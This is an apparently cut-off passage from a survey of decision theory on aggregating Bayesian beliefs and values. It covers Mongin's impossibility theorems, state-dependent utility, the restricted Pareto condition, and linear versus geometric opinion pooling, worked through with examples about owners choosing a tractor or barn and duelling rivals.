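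A group that copies Dick is indifferent in the first choice, even though Jane has a preference and Dick has no objection. A group that copies Jane is indifferent in the second, where only Dick has a preference. Both groups therefore violate strong Pareto. No other group can satisfy it either, because strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, which already requires the group to copy one of the two. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin reports the same division for larger groups, where weak Pareto leads to dictatorial results and strong Pareto to contradiction.

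### The theorem in general form

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, restate the 1989 result as their Theorem 1. Two members maximize expected utility with probabilities P₁ and P₂ and utilities U₁ and U₂. The probabilities differ, and the utilities differ by more than the choice of zero and unit. There are also two rewards that both members rank in the same strict order. Then:

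- Under weak Pareto, the only expected-utility preferences open to the group are those given by (P₁, U₁) and (P₂, U₂).
- Under strong Pareto, there are none.

The same result holds for disagreements of any size. Let h be half the gap between the members' probabilities for some event, and k half the gap between their utilities for some reward. For Dick and Jane these are 0.1 and 0.15. Bets built in the same way require the product of the group's differences from the two midpoints to exceed hk − ε. The rectangle limits these differences to h and k in either direction, so only two corners remain possible. If the member with the higher probability for the event has the lower utility for the reward, the same argument works with the event's opposite.

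The argument so far covers only one event, E, and one reward, r. Suppose the group has Dick's probability for E and his utility for r, and take another event, F, on which the members also disagree. The same argument, applied to F and r, shows that the group must match either Dick or Jane on both. Its utility for r is already Dick's, so its probability for F must be Dick's too. The same reasoning, with E held fixed, covers every other reward that the members value differently. Where the members agree, the simple bets force the group to agree with them. The group must therefore copy Dick on every event and reward, so it can't combine his view of the weather with Jane's view of the economy.

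If Dick and Jane gave r the same utility, the rectangle would collapse into a line, and every probability from 0.1 to 0.3 would satisfy weak Pareto. If their utilities differ even slightly, only the two ends of the range satisfy it. Seidenfeld and colleagues stress how odd this is mathematically. The usual proofs about expected utility rely on anything between two acceptable solutions also being acceptable, and here nothing between them is. They respond by letting the group leave some options unranked.

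How much two people can lose by compromising depends on how much they disagree. A group at the midpoint between Dick and Jane rejects a bet that both prefer, but in the family above each of them loses less than 0.015, on a scale where the best reward is worth 1. If both of their disagreements were a tenth as large, the corresponding limit would be 0.00015. The theorem rules out a compromise that never violates the Pareto principle, but two people with nearly the same views could reasonably adopt the average and accept an occasional small violation.

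### When the members want exactly opposite things

The assumption that both members rank some pair of rewards alike excludes the case where their utilities are diametrically opposed. Ada's and Ben's are opposed if a tractor and a barn are the only possible outcomes, because Ada prefers the tractor and Ben prefers the barn. In this case the group has solutions that copy neither member, but they are strange, since the group has to take one member's side on values and hold beliefs more extreme than that member's.

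Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.4. Any plan they both prefer to another must offer a higher chance of the tractor in a dry summer and a lower chance in a wet one. Ada accepts this exchange at 0.7, and anyone who shares her wishes and is more confident of a dry summer will like it even better. So a group respects everything the two owners agree on if it has Ada's wishes and gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8, or if it has Ben's wishes and gives it any probability below 0.4.

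Choosing a probability between the two forecasts does not avoid the conflict. Suppose the group adopts Ada's wishes and gives a dry summer a probability of 0.55, halfway between her forecast and Ben's. The neighbour's plan is a tractor if the summer is dry and a barn if it is wet. A second plan is to toss a coin between tractor and barn if the summer is dry, and to buy the tractor if it is wet. Ada values the neighbour's plan at 0.7 and the second at 0.65, and Ben values them at 0.6 and 0.2, so both prefer the neighbour's. The group prefers the second, because it values the neighbour's plan at 0.55 and the second at 0.725.

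Adding up the members' expected utilities with unequal weights gives the extreme solutions. If Ada's weight is four times Ben's, the sum ranks plans exactly as Ada would if she gave a dry summer a probability of 0.8. Because both weights are positive, the group satisfies even strong Pareto. With equal weights, however, the sum increases with the chance of getting a tractor in a dry summer and decreases with the chance of getting one in a wet summer. No fixed preference between tractors and barns could produce that ranking.

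This is hardly a compromise, since the group adopts one owner's wishes and moves further from the other's forecast. The exception also disappears if the money might instead go on a repair bill that both owners consider worse than either purchase. Both then rank the tractor above the bill, and the theorem applies in full.

### Autocratic solutions and Arrow's dictator

The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, the best known in social choice. Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required weak Pareto and independence, the condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. He proved that any such rule has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences become the group's whatever the others prefer.

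Dick's position in an autocratic solution is weaker than a dictator's in one respect. The 1989 theorem covers a single set of opinions, so it doesn't determine what the group would do if the members thought differently. Suppose the group copies whichever member gives E the lower probability. At present that is Dick, but if the two exchanged opinions it would be Jane, so neither is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Dick's position is stronger than a dictator's in another respect, because the group shares his indifference as well as his preferences, while under Arrow's theorem the group may still have a preference where the dictator has none.

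An autocrat chosen by a fair rule may be less objectionable than a permanent dictator, but the other member still has no influence on how the group ranks its options. As Kadane and colleagues remark, letting one member decide every question is hardly a compromise. When the members are advisers, it also wastes the others' advice. Mongin imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank possible new policies because the insurer can't work out the experts' probabilities. An insurer who adopts one expert's whole ranking has little reason to consult the others.

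A familiar way around Arrow's theorem, which Amartya Sen did much to develop, is to let the rule compare one person's gains with another's, which Arrow's rules can't do. Such a rule can add up utilities or favour the worst-off person, so it needs no dictator. This doesn't help Dick and Jane, because the proof never restricts the information that the group may use. The group may choose P and U in any way it likes, including by judging that r would benefit Jane four times as much as Dick, but the bets still exclude every pair except the members' own. Comparisons of utility could give the group a reason to side with Jane, but they can't make a third pair acceptable. Letting the utility of a reward vary with the state doesn't help much either. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, by the same three authors, found that a compromise then exists only under very restrictive conditions.

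## The general impossibility theorems and the assumptions behind them

The two-person theorem does not always extend to larger groups, because a third member sometimes makes possible the kind of compromise that Dick and Jane cannot reach. Most larger groups still face the same difficulty. The general theorems show which groups can avoid it and how much the results depend on easily overlooked assumptions.

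### Why group beliefs and group values get in each other's way

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a version for groups of any size. Suppose that each of n members satisfies Savage's axioms, with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ and utilities U₁ to Uₙ. The group satisfies them too, with probabilities P and utilities U, and Pareto indifference holds. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value for an act must then be a weighted sum of the members' values:

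V(f) = a₁V₁(f) + … + aₙVₙ(f) + b.

Here each Vᵢ is an expected utility calculated with member i's own probabilities. Harsanyi's proof mixes options using lotteries with known probabilities, which Savage's framework doesn't include. Mongin relies instead on the divisibility of events, the property that lets one small disagreement produce an unlimited number of cases of spurious unanimity.

Two requirements follow, the first of which concerns values. A sure outcome is also an act, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with the same weights a₁ to aₙ, plus a constant.

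The second concerns beliefs. Suppose the group can replace outcome y with outcome x if event E happens. This changes the group's value by P(E)·[U(x) − U(y)] and member i's value by Pᵢ(E)·[Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y)]. Putting these changes into the formula and solving for P(E) gives

P(E) = c₁P₁(E) + … + cₙPₙ(E), where cᵢ = aᵢ[Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)].

The weights c₁ to cₙ sum to 1, so the group's probability is a kind of average of the members' probabilities, although some weights may be negative. The group's utility and probability must therefore be *affine* in the members' utilities and probabilities respectively, meaning that each is a weighted sum plus a constant.

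These requirements conflict because each member's forecast counts in proportion to how much that member cares about the difference between x and y. The group's probability of a dry summer has to be close to Ada's if she badly wants the prize and Ben hardly values it, and close to Ben's if the reverse is true. But the group has only one probability, whatever the prize.

The algebra shows how little room this leaves. Set everyone's utility for some outcome at zero, so that the constants disappear. Getting outcome x in state s, and the zero outcome otherwise, is worth P(s)·U(x) to the group, and this must equal the weighted sum of what it is worth to the members. For two members,

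(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂)(a₁U₁ + a₂U₂) = a₁P₁U₁ + a₂P₂U₂.

Multiplying out the left side gives

c₁a₁P₁U₁ + c₁a₂P₁U₂ + c₂a₁P₂U₁ + c₂a₂P₂U₂.

The two middle terms combine one member's beliefs with the other's values, and the right side has no such terms. If the members are diverse enough, no term can cancel another, so the two sides must match term by term. Then c₁a₂ and c₂a₁ are zero, c₁a₁ equals a₁, and c₂a₂ equals a₂. If a₁ is not zero, c₁ must be 1, which makes a₂ zero, and the group copies member 1. With n members the left side has n² terms and the right side only n, but the reasoning is the same. For members who are diverse enough, the theorem has two parts:

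- Under weak Pareto, the group must copy both the probabilities and the utilities of one member.
- Under strong Pareto, no group preference satisfies the premises, because every weight must be positive and the equations allow only one that isn't zero.

Mongin also shows that if only the members' utilities are diverse, every member with a non-zero weight must have the same probabilities as the group. For example, if three people out of five share a forecast, the group can adopt it and add up those three people's utilities, but it must ignore the other two. If instead only the probabilities are diverse, every member with a non-zero weight must have the group's utilities or their exact opposite.

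### How a third member can make a compromise possible

The precise condition on utilities is *affine independence*. The members' utilities are affinely independent if the only numbers k₀ to kₙ that make

k₁U₁(x) + … + kₙUₙ(x) + k₀ = 0

for every outcome x are all zeros. In other words, one can't calculate any member's utilities by scaling the others', adding them up and adding a constant. For probabilities the constant makes no difference, and the condition is ordinary linear independence.

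Mongin gives an equivalent condition in terms of preferences. For each member, there must be two lotteries such that this member strictly prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. This kind of diversity guarantees some agreement, because everyone prefers an equal-chance mixture of the lotteries that members prefer in their own pairs to an equal-chance mixture of the ones they reject.

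For two members, affine independence fails only if one of them is indifferent among all outcomes, or if their utilities are the same or exactly opposed, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The condition is much harder for large groups to satisfy. With ten outcomes, at most nine utility functions can be affinely independent, so a committee of fifty always violates it. Mongin showed that compromises can exist when independence fails.

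Suppose Ada and Ben take on a third owner, Cara. The money will go on a tractor, a barn or a repair bill, and all three owners value the repair bill at 0. The group adds up their utilities with equal weights.

| | Probability of a dry summer | Utility of tractor | Utility of barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.7 | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 0.3 | 8 | 1 |
| Group | 0.5 | 22 | 11 |

The group's probability must be the average of the three forecasts, weighted by how much each owner values the prize. For the tractor, the average is (10 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.3)/22 = 0.5, and for the barn it is (4 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3)/11 = 0.5. Because the two averages are equal, the group in the table ranks all plans in the same order as the sum of the owners' expected utilities. It satisfies strong Pareto without copying any owner's forecast or values. Without Cara, the averages would be about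 0.61 and 0.52, and no positive weights for Ada and Ben would make them equal.

With other weights, the same three owners could settle on any probability between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.6, the weights of Ada, Ben and Cara would be in the ratio 12:3:4. This is possible because Ada's utilities equal Cara's plus half of Ben's, and Ben and Cara both give a dry summer a lower probability than she does. Ben and Cara, combined in those proportions, want what Ada wants, so the group can treat the dispute as one about facts. If Ada's probability lay between theirs, no positive weights would work.

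The owners must also disagree about only one thing, or about several things in the same pattern. Ada's forecast is 0.3 above Ben's, and Ben's is 0.1 above Cara's. If they also disagreed about an early frost, the compromise would still work only if the gaps between their frost forecasts had the same three-to-one ratio. People who disagree about several unrelated matters will rarely meet this condition. This way out can therefore work for a group with one disputed fact and a few possible outcomes, but it probably won't help a government or a large firm.

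### Rules that must work for all opinions

Mongin's theorem, like the one about Dick and Jane, concerns a single *profile*, the full list of the members' probabilities and utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that turn any profile into group beliefs and group values. They imposed three conditions:

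- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
- When the members' beliefs are unanimous, the group shares them.
- The group's decision is always Pareto optimal, so it never chooses an act when every member prefers another available one.

They proved that only dictatorial procedures for beliefs satisfy all three. One fixed member's probabilities become the group's, whatever the others believe.

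The first condition describes a division of labour that many institutions aim for, in which experts settle the facts and elected representatives settle the values. With two members, the earlier theorem shows why this condition leads to a dictator. Suppose the group currently copies Dick, but he and Jane then change their beliefs and keep their values. The group's values depend only on the members' values, so they are still Dick's. If the two still disagree about the facts, the group must copy one person completely, so it also adopts Dick's new beliefs. If they now agree, the group adopts the beliefs they share, which are also Dick's. A rule that copies whichever member gives E the lower probability avoids a fixed dictator only by violating the first condition, since a change in beliefs can switch the group from Dick's values to Jane's.

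The two kinds of theorem constrain different groups. Mongin's theorem doesn't apply to Ada, Ben and Cara, because their present opinions happen to allow a compromise. Hylland and Zeckhauser's does apply if they want a fixed procedure that will also handle whatever opinions they hold next year. A group that decides only once doesn't need such a procedure, but Mongin's theorem still applies to it if its members are diverse enough.

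Peter Hammond reached a matching result in 1981 for welfare functions, which rank distributions of goods by the utilities they give to people. An ex ante welfare function combines people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. An ex post function evaluates the distribution in each state, then averages these evaluations using the planner's probabilities. In general, the two can give the same ranking only if everyone has the same probabilities.

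To see why, suppose that Ada and Ben each consume the same amount of grain in a dry summer as in a wet one, and that the planner considers moving a little grain from Ben to Ada in only one of these states. The ex ante function multiplies Ada's gain by her probability for that state and Ben's loss by his. For a dry summer, Ada's probability is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4, a ratio of 1.75. For a wet summer, hers is 0.3 and his is 0.6, a ratio of 0.5. Relative to Ben's loss, Ada's gain therefore counts 3.5 times as much in a dry summer as in a wet one. The ex post function must weigh the gain against the loss in the same way in both summers, because the distribution of grain is the same in both.

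Mongin and Pivato point out that Hammond, and Ross Starr before him in 1973, relied on strong economic assumptions that later proofs do not need, such as smooth utilities that increase with a person's own consumption. They think this work is valuable mainly because it connects the impossibility to the conflict between judging welfare before and after people learn the state.

### Letting the value of an outcome depend on the state

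Mongin's 1995 theorem follows Savage in assuming that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. This assumption is often false. For example, most people value money less in states where they are dead, which matters for life insurance. Mongin and Pivato mention a planner who cares about the distribution of income in normal times, but would presumably be indifferent to it if global warming had nearly destroyed life on earth.

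Without this assumption, any group can have a compromise. Give the members positive weights w₁ to wₙ, and choose any probabilities q that are above zero in every state. Define the group's utility for outcome c in state s as

v(s, c) = [w₁P₁(s)U₁(c) + … + wₙPₙ(s)Uₙ(c)] / q(s).

When the group calculates the expected utility of an act, it multiplies v(s, c) by q(s), so q(s) cancels. The result is

w₁V₁(f) + … + wₙVₙ(f),

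the weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities. The group therefore maximizes expected utility and satisfies strong Pareto. Mongin shows that, as long as there is some pair of acts that all members rank in the same strict order, sums of this kind are also the only solutions.

The difficulty is that q could be almost anything. In the original case without Cara, Ada values only the tractor and Ben only the barn, each at 1, and Ada's forecast is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4. With equal weights, the group has infinitely many descriptions, including these two.

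| Group's utility for | If it gives a dry summer 0.5 | If it gives a dry summer 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor, dry summer | 1.4 | 0.875 |
| Barn, dry summer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tractor, wet summer | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Barn, wet summer | 1.2 | 3 |

The neighbour's plan has a value of 1.3 in both columns, and the reverse plan has a value of 0.7. Every other plan also has the same value in both, so the group's choices can't show which column is correct. The group also prefers a tractor in a dry summer and a barn in a wet one, although neither owner thinks the weather affects the value of a tractor or a barn. These preferences seem to be tastes, but they include the owners' forecasts.

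*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) describes the same trade-off. Dropping the assumption allows a continuum of compromises, but an agent's preferences then severely underdetermine their probabilities and utilities. Mongin thinks this avoids the paradox but abandons the Bayesian account of rationality.

How much this matters depends on the group's purpose. If Ada and Ben only need to choose a purchase, the weighted sum gives them a consistent ranking that respects everything they agree on. But if an insurer consults a panel to find out how likely a flood is, the weighted sum won't provide that information.

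Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed recovering an agent's probabilities by first asking how the agent would rank acts if the states had given probabilities. Because these probabilities are known, the agent's utilities in each state can be worked out from the answers. Together with the agent's actual preferences, these utilities then give the agent's actual probabilities. This method would distinguish Ada from the person who makes the same choices only because they value everything more when it is dry. If both were told to assume that dry and wet summers were equally likely, Ada would be indifferent between a prize in a dry summer and the same prize in a wet one, while the other person would still prefer the prize in the dry summer.

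Once this method fixes everyone's utilities, the impossibility largely returns. Schervish and his co-authors found this for two members, and Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory* (1998) examines groups of any size. For two members, Mongin assumes that they rank some pair of acts alike and applies weak Pareto to both the actual and the hypothetical preferences. It follows that in each state, either the group's probability must equal one member's, or the group and both members must have the same utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

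For larger groups, the restriction covers only those states in which the members' utilities are affinely independent. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers who, in good weather, have different concerns: one cares only whether they climb or canoe, and the other only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four activities they do. The group must then copy one person's beliefs about the relative likelihood of different kinds of good weather, but need not do so for different kinds of bad weather. Mongin also gives an example with three members in which the utilities are not affinely independent and the group copies nobody's beliefs.

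The method is open to question because people may not be able to say what they would prefer if they held probabilities other than their own. The economist Jacques Drèze also objected to relying on what people say instead of what they choose. Mongin concluded that state-dependent utility does not resolve the paradox, even though it weakens the original restrictions.

### What each premise contributes

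It is hard to weaken the remaining premise, about the group's rationality, enough to avoid the impossibility. Savage's central axiom is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires a choice between two acts to depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility survives if this axiom is replaced with the milder condition of *statewise dominance*, which requires the group to prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. In the example of Dick and Jane, the average of their utilities is higher under bet B than under bet A whether or not E happens, so dominance alone makes the group choose B even though both members prefer A.

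| Premise | What dropping it leads to |
|---|---|
| Members have different beliefs | The group can use the common probabilities and a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. |
| Members have different values | The group can use the common utilities and a weighted average of probabilities. |
| Members' probabilities and utilities are algebraically independent | If both kinds of independence fail, some groups of three or more can compromise. |
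| Strong Pareto, leaving only weak Pareto | The group can copy one member. |
| Ex ante Pareto | The group can combine beliefs and values separately, but it will sometimes reject an act that every member prefers. |
| Separate procedures for beliefs and values | The group can copy different members under different profiles, so it needs no permanent dictator. |
| Utility does not depend on the state | The group can use a weighted sum of expected utilities, but its choices no longer reveal its beliefs. |
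| The group satisfies the sure-thing principle | The impossibility remains unless the group also gives up statewise dominance. |

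## Respecting unanimity only where beliefs are shared

Agreement between Ada and Ben is most doubtful when it rests on opposed forecasts, so a natural response is to apply the ex ante Pareto principle only where their forecasts match. Gilboa and colleagues proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 2004. A group that follows it can maximize expected utility while drawing on every member's beliefs and values. But the rule has problems when members have private information and when they all learn something new.

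### The restricted Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if all members give the same probability to each of its outcomes. If Ada and Ben agree that a die is fair, then buying a tractor if it shows a six and a barn otherwise is a lottery, because both give the tractor one chance in six. The neighbour's plan depends on the weather, so it isn't a lottery. The *restricted Pareto condition* requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

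The condition doesn't apply to the duel, or to the pair of bets that ruled out a compromise between Dick and Jane, because the members disagree about the probability of the event that decides the outcome. The midpoint between Dick and Jane therefore becomes acceptable. But the condition also excludes some agreements that nobody would call spurious. Dick and Jane both prefer a simple bet on E to a 9 per cent chance of the same reward, but this agreement doesn't count because their probabilities for E differ.

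The theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximize expected utility in Savage's framework. The restricted Pareto condition then holds if and only if the group's probabilities and utilities have the form

P = c₁P₁ + … + cₙPₙ, where c₁ to cₙ sum to 1, and

U = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The second equation is Harsanyi's. The first is more surprising, because a condition about events on which members agree restricts the group's beliefs about events on which they disagree. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and an early frost 0.30, while Ben gives them 0.4 and 0.28. If the group gives a dry summer a probability of 0.55, halfway between their forecasts, it must also give an early frost the halfway value, 0.29.

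Gilboa and colleagues also found this encouraging for political reasons. If aggregation were impossible, a party that won a majority by chance might feel excused from trying to represent everyone else.

### From even chances to weighted sums

The proof begins with an event E that every member gives a probability of one half. Suppose the group prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act yields x if E happens and y otherwise, and a second act does the reverse. Mongin used these acts to construct spurious unanimity, but here every member sees an even chance of x in both and is indifferent between them. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give E a probability of one half.

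Next, the group's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for it. Suppose Ada gives both E and F a probability of 0.7, and Ben gives both 0.4, but the group gives E 0.5 and F 0.6. Let G be the event that a fair coin lands heads and E happens, or that it lands tails and F doesn't. Ada's probability for G is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, and Ben's is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. The group's is (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45, which contradicts the first step.

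Savage's framework doesn't include coins, but Lyapunov's theorem replaces them. Each event has a list of the probabilities that the group and each member give it. The theorem implies that these lists form a convex set, so for any two events there is a third to which the group and every member give a probability halfway between those of the first two, and likewise for any other mixture. The rule that turns the members' probabilities into the group's must therefore preserve mixtures, so, as in Harsanyi's theorem, it is a weighted sum plus a constant. The constant is zero because everyone gives an impossible event probability 0, and the weights sum to 1 because everyone gives a certain event probability 1.

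Lyapunov's theorem also guarantees that, for any list of probabilities summing to 1, one can divide the states into events to which all members assign exactly those probabilities. The group assigns the same probabilities, because the weights on members' beliefs sum to 1. Every lottery in Harsanyi's framework therefore corresponds to an act, and the equation for utilities follows from his theorem.

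### Choosing the weights

The theorem allows almost any weights. A group can satisfy the condition by copying Ada in everything, or by combining her beliefs with Ben's values. Weights can even be negative, as long as no event ends up with a negative probability. With −0.5 for Ada's beliefs and 1.5 for Ben's, the group puts a dry summer at 0.25 and an early frost at 0.27, below both owners' figures. Gilboa and colleagues note that conditions from Harsanyi and Mongin exclude negative weights, and that stronger versions also exclude zero weights. For beliefs, the extra condition is that the group must consider one event more likely than another whenever all the members do.

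Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, objects that even then the weights can change arbitrarily whenever the members' opinions change. The equation for values may also place no restriction on the group's utility function. If the group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, and weights can be negative, one can usually write any utility function as a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

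Brandl fixes the weights with conditions on how the group responds to changes in opinion. Two of them do most of the work:

- *Restricted monotonicity*: suppose the group is indifferent between two acts, and one member is indifferent about everything. If this member comes to prefer the first act, and gives the outcomes of both acts the same probabilities as the group did, the group must now prefer the first act too.
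- *Independence of redundant acts*: the group's ranking of a set of acts must not depend on acts outside the set, if every act outside it has an equivalent inside it in every member's eyes.

With four more standard conditions, including equal treatment of members, only one rule remains. It averages the beliefs of all members who care about anything, scales each member's utilities so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, and adds up the scaled utilities. The proof assumes at least three members and at least four outcomes, and it does not cover groups whose members all have the same or exactly opposite values.

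The scaling can change which option the rule favours. In the original duel, each man's scaled utilities are 1 for winning, 5/6 for not duelling and 0 for losing. The duel totals 1 whoever wins, and not duelling totals 5/3, so the rule rejects the duel. Suppose instead that one man cares only about winning and doesn't mind dying. His scaled utilities are 1, 0 and 0, so the total for not duelling falls to 5/6 and the rule favours the duel. The other man's fear of death counts for no more than this man's wish to win. Readers who think that some people have more at stake than others will find this hard to accept, though a planner who can't compare people's gains and losses may have no better scale.

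### Two draws from an urn

Mongin had already considered a broader rule in 1997, under which unanimity counts when members agree on how to rank both the events and the outcomes behind their preference. Dick and Jane's shared preference for the bet on E would count under this rule. He rejected it because of an example about private information, which is also an objection to the restricted condition.

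An urn contains black and white balls, of which 10 per cent are white. Ada and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. A planner knows what the urn contains but sees neither ball. The planner asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Before drawing, both would have said 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. Anyone who draws a black ball will say 90 per cent, because the number is then even only if the other ball is black too. Anyone who draws a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the other ball would have to be white.

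Suppose Ada and Ben both say 10 per cent. The planner can infer that both balls were white, so the event is certain. But because Ada and Ben give it the same probability, a bet on it counts as a lottery, and the restricted condition requires the group to assign it 10 per cent too. Linear pooling gives this figure whatever the weights.

The example works only if Ada and Ben have different private evidence and update on it correctly. The planner must not see the evidence directly but must be able to infer it from their answers. Finally, Ada and Ben must not hear each other's answers. If they did, each would realize that the other had drawn a white ball, both would become certain that the number was even, and the planner could safely agree. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of such exchanges would always make unanimous probabilities trustworthy, and that only an unlimited exchange, like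 the one in Aumann's theorem, would do so.

The urn example is therefore a serious problem for a planner who questions experts separately. It matters much less for two owners who have shared all their records and still disagree about the summer forecast, because neither has evidence that the other lacks.

### Shared beliefs with conflicting grounds

People can also share a probability for conflicting reasons when nobody has private information. Dietrich calls a unanimous preference *indirectly spurious* if the shared beliefs behind it rest on other beliefs that conflict. In his example, everyone wants Britain to stay in the European Union because they expect leaving to harm the economy. Some expect harm because they think the government's advisers predicted it and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

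Suppose the first group gives a probability of 0.8 both to the advisers' having predicted harm and to their being right, and treats the two as independent. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second group gives both a probability of 0.2 and also arrives at 0.68. Averaging the groups' probabilities for each of the two underlying events gives 0.5, and the probability of harm then becomes 0.5 as well. This is the same kind of reversal as in Nehring's investment example. Under the restricted condition, 0.68 counts as a shared belief, because the condition depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on how people reached them.

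*Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) describes a related problem called *complementary ignorance*, in which members share a probability only because each lacks information that another has. The urn is one case. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives another, in which the planner is partly ignorant too. The possible states form a central region and three corners. Two members and the planner each learn that the truth lies either in the centre or in one corner, and the corner is different for each of them. All three give the centre a probability of 25 per cent, although any two of them could deduce that the truth lies there if they pooled their information.

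Pivato and Tchouante add that the planner could have avoided this mistake. A planner who knows the members' probabilities well enough to apply the restricted condition also knows which states each member has ruled out. The planner could have combined that information instead of adopting the members' shared probability.

### When everyone hears the same news

Linear pooling has another problem, which arises even if everyone receives the same information. Dietrich illustrates it with a new version of the duel. In state 1 the first man is stronger and would win. The second man would win in the other two states, because he is stronger in state 2 and has a better weapon in state 3. The first man values winning at 1 and dying at −5, while the second values winning at 1 and dying at 0. Both value no duel at 0. The group averages their utilities, so a duel is worth 0.5 to it if the first man wins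 and −2 if the second does. Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon, which rules out state 3.

| | States 1, 2, 3 before the news | Value of duel before | States 1, 2 after the news | Value of duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pooling | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.19 |
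| Group, geometric pooling | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.01 |

The linearly pooled group values the duel at −0.19 after the news. If it had instead updated its own earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule, they would have become 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, and the duel would have been worth 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.17 × 2 = 0.08. So the group planned to favour the duel if this news came, but now opposes it. A group that changes its plans in this way can be led, like other incoherent agents, into a sequence of losing bets.

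*Geometric pooling* avoids the problem. For each state, it raises each member's probability to a power, which is that member's weight, and multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products to sum to 1 across the states. The first man thinks state 1 is 17 times as likely as state 2, and the second thinks they are equally likely. With a weight of 1/2 each, the group's ratio is the square root of 17 × 1, about 4.1. News that rules out state 3 doesn't change either man's ratio, so it doesn't change the group's.

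Dietrich proves that this is essentially the only solution. He assumes that the members' values stay fixed, that the number of states is finite and not exactly two, and that there is always some state that all the members think possible. He then imposes three requirements:

- *Minimal Pareto*: if the members give the same probability to every event, and each is indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
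- *Continuity*: small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.
- *Dynamic rationality*: when all the members learn the same event, the group's new preferences are its old ones, updated on that event.

If a rule gives the group expected-utility preferences, it meets all three requirements if and only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by geometric pooling. The weights on beliefs cannot be negative and must sum to 1, but the weights on values can have any sign unless one strengthens minimal Pareto. With only two states, as in Ada and Ben's choice between a dry and a wet summer, linear pooling also meets the requirements, because any news that rules out one state leaves only the other and so ends the disagreement about which is true.

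Minimal Pareto applies only when members agree about everything, including the grounds for their beliefs, so it also excludes indirectly spurious agreement. Geometric pooling also gives the right answer in the urn example if the states specify both draws. Ada knows that she drew a white ball, so she gives zero probability to any state in which she didn't, and Ben does the same for his draw. A single zero makes the product zero, so only the state with two white balls remains. But this works only because the evidence rules states out completely. If the group distinguishes just two states, an even and an odd number of white balls, geometric pooling gives 10 per cent, the same wrong answer as linear pooling.

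This dependence on how finely one divides the states is the main argument for linear pooling, whose results don't change when one splits a state in two, provided the members' other probabilities stay the same. Dietrich replies that in practice those probabilities often change, because describing the possibilities in more detail makes people reconsider. This reply weakens the argument, but it doesn't help a planner decide which set of states to use.

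Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, doubts that dynamic rationality is desirable. In his example, Alice gives a 90 per cent chance to no disease outbreak and 10 per cent to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions, and trusts both experts equally, may well give each possibility a probability of one half. But someone who knows their earlier opinions has reason to trust Alice less. Averaging the earlier opinions and then updating gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent.

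The same thing happens in Dietrich's duel. The first man gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so updating the averaged beliefs raises the first man's weight from a half to three quarters. Averaging their updated beliefs with equal weights ignores how well each man predicted the news. Geometric pooling is consistent because it never raises anyone's weight for having expected the news. A group that wants consistency but also wants to give more weight to members who predicted well can average their beliefs once and only update after that, but the group's beliefs will then depend on the members' initial beliefs as well as their current ones.

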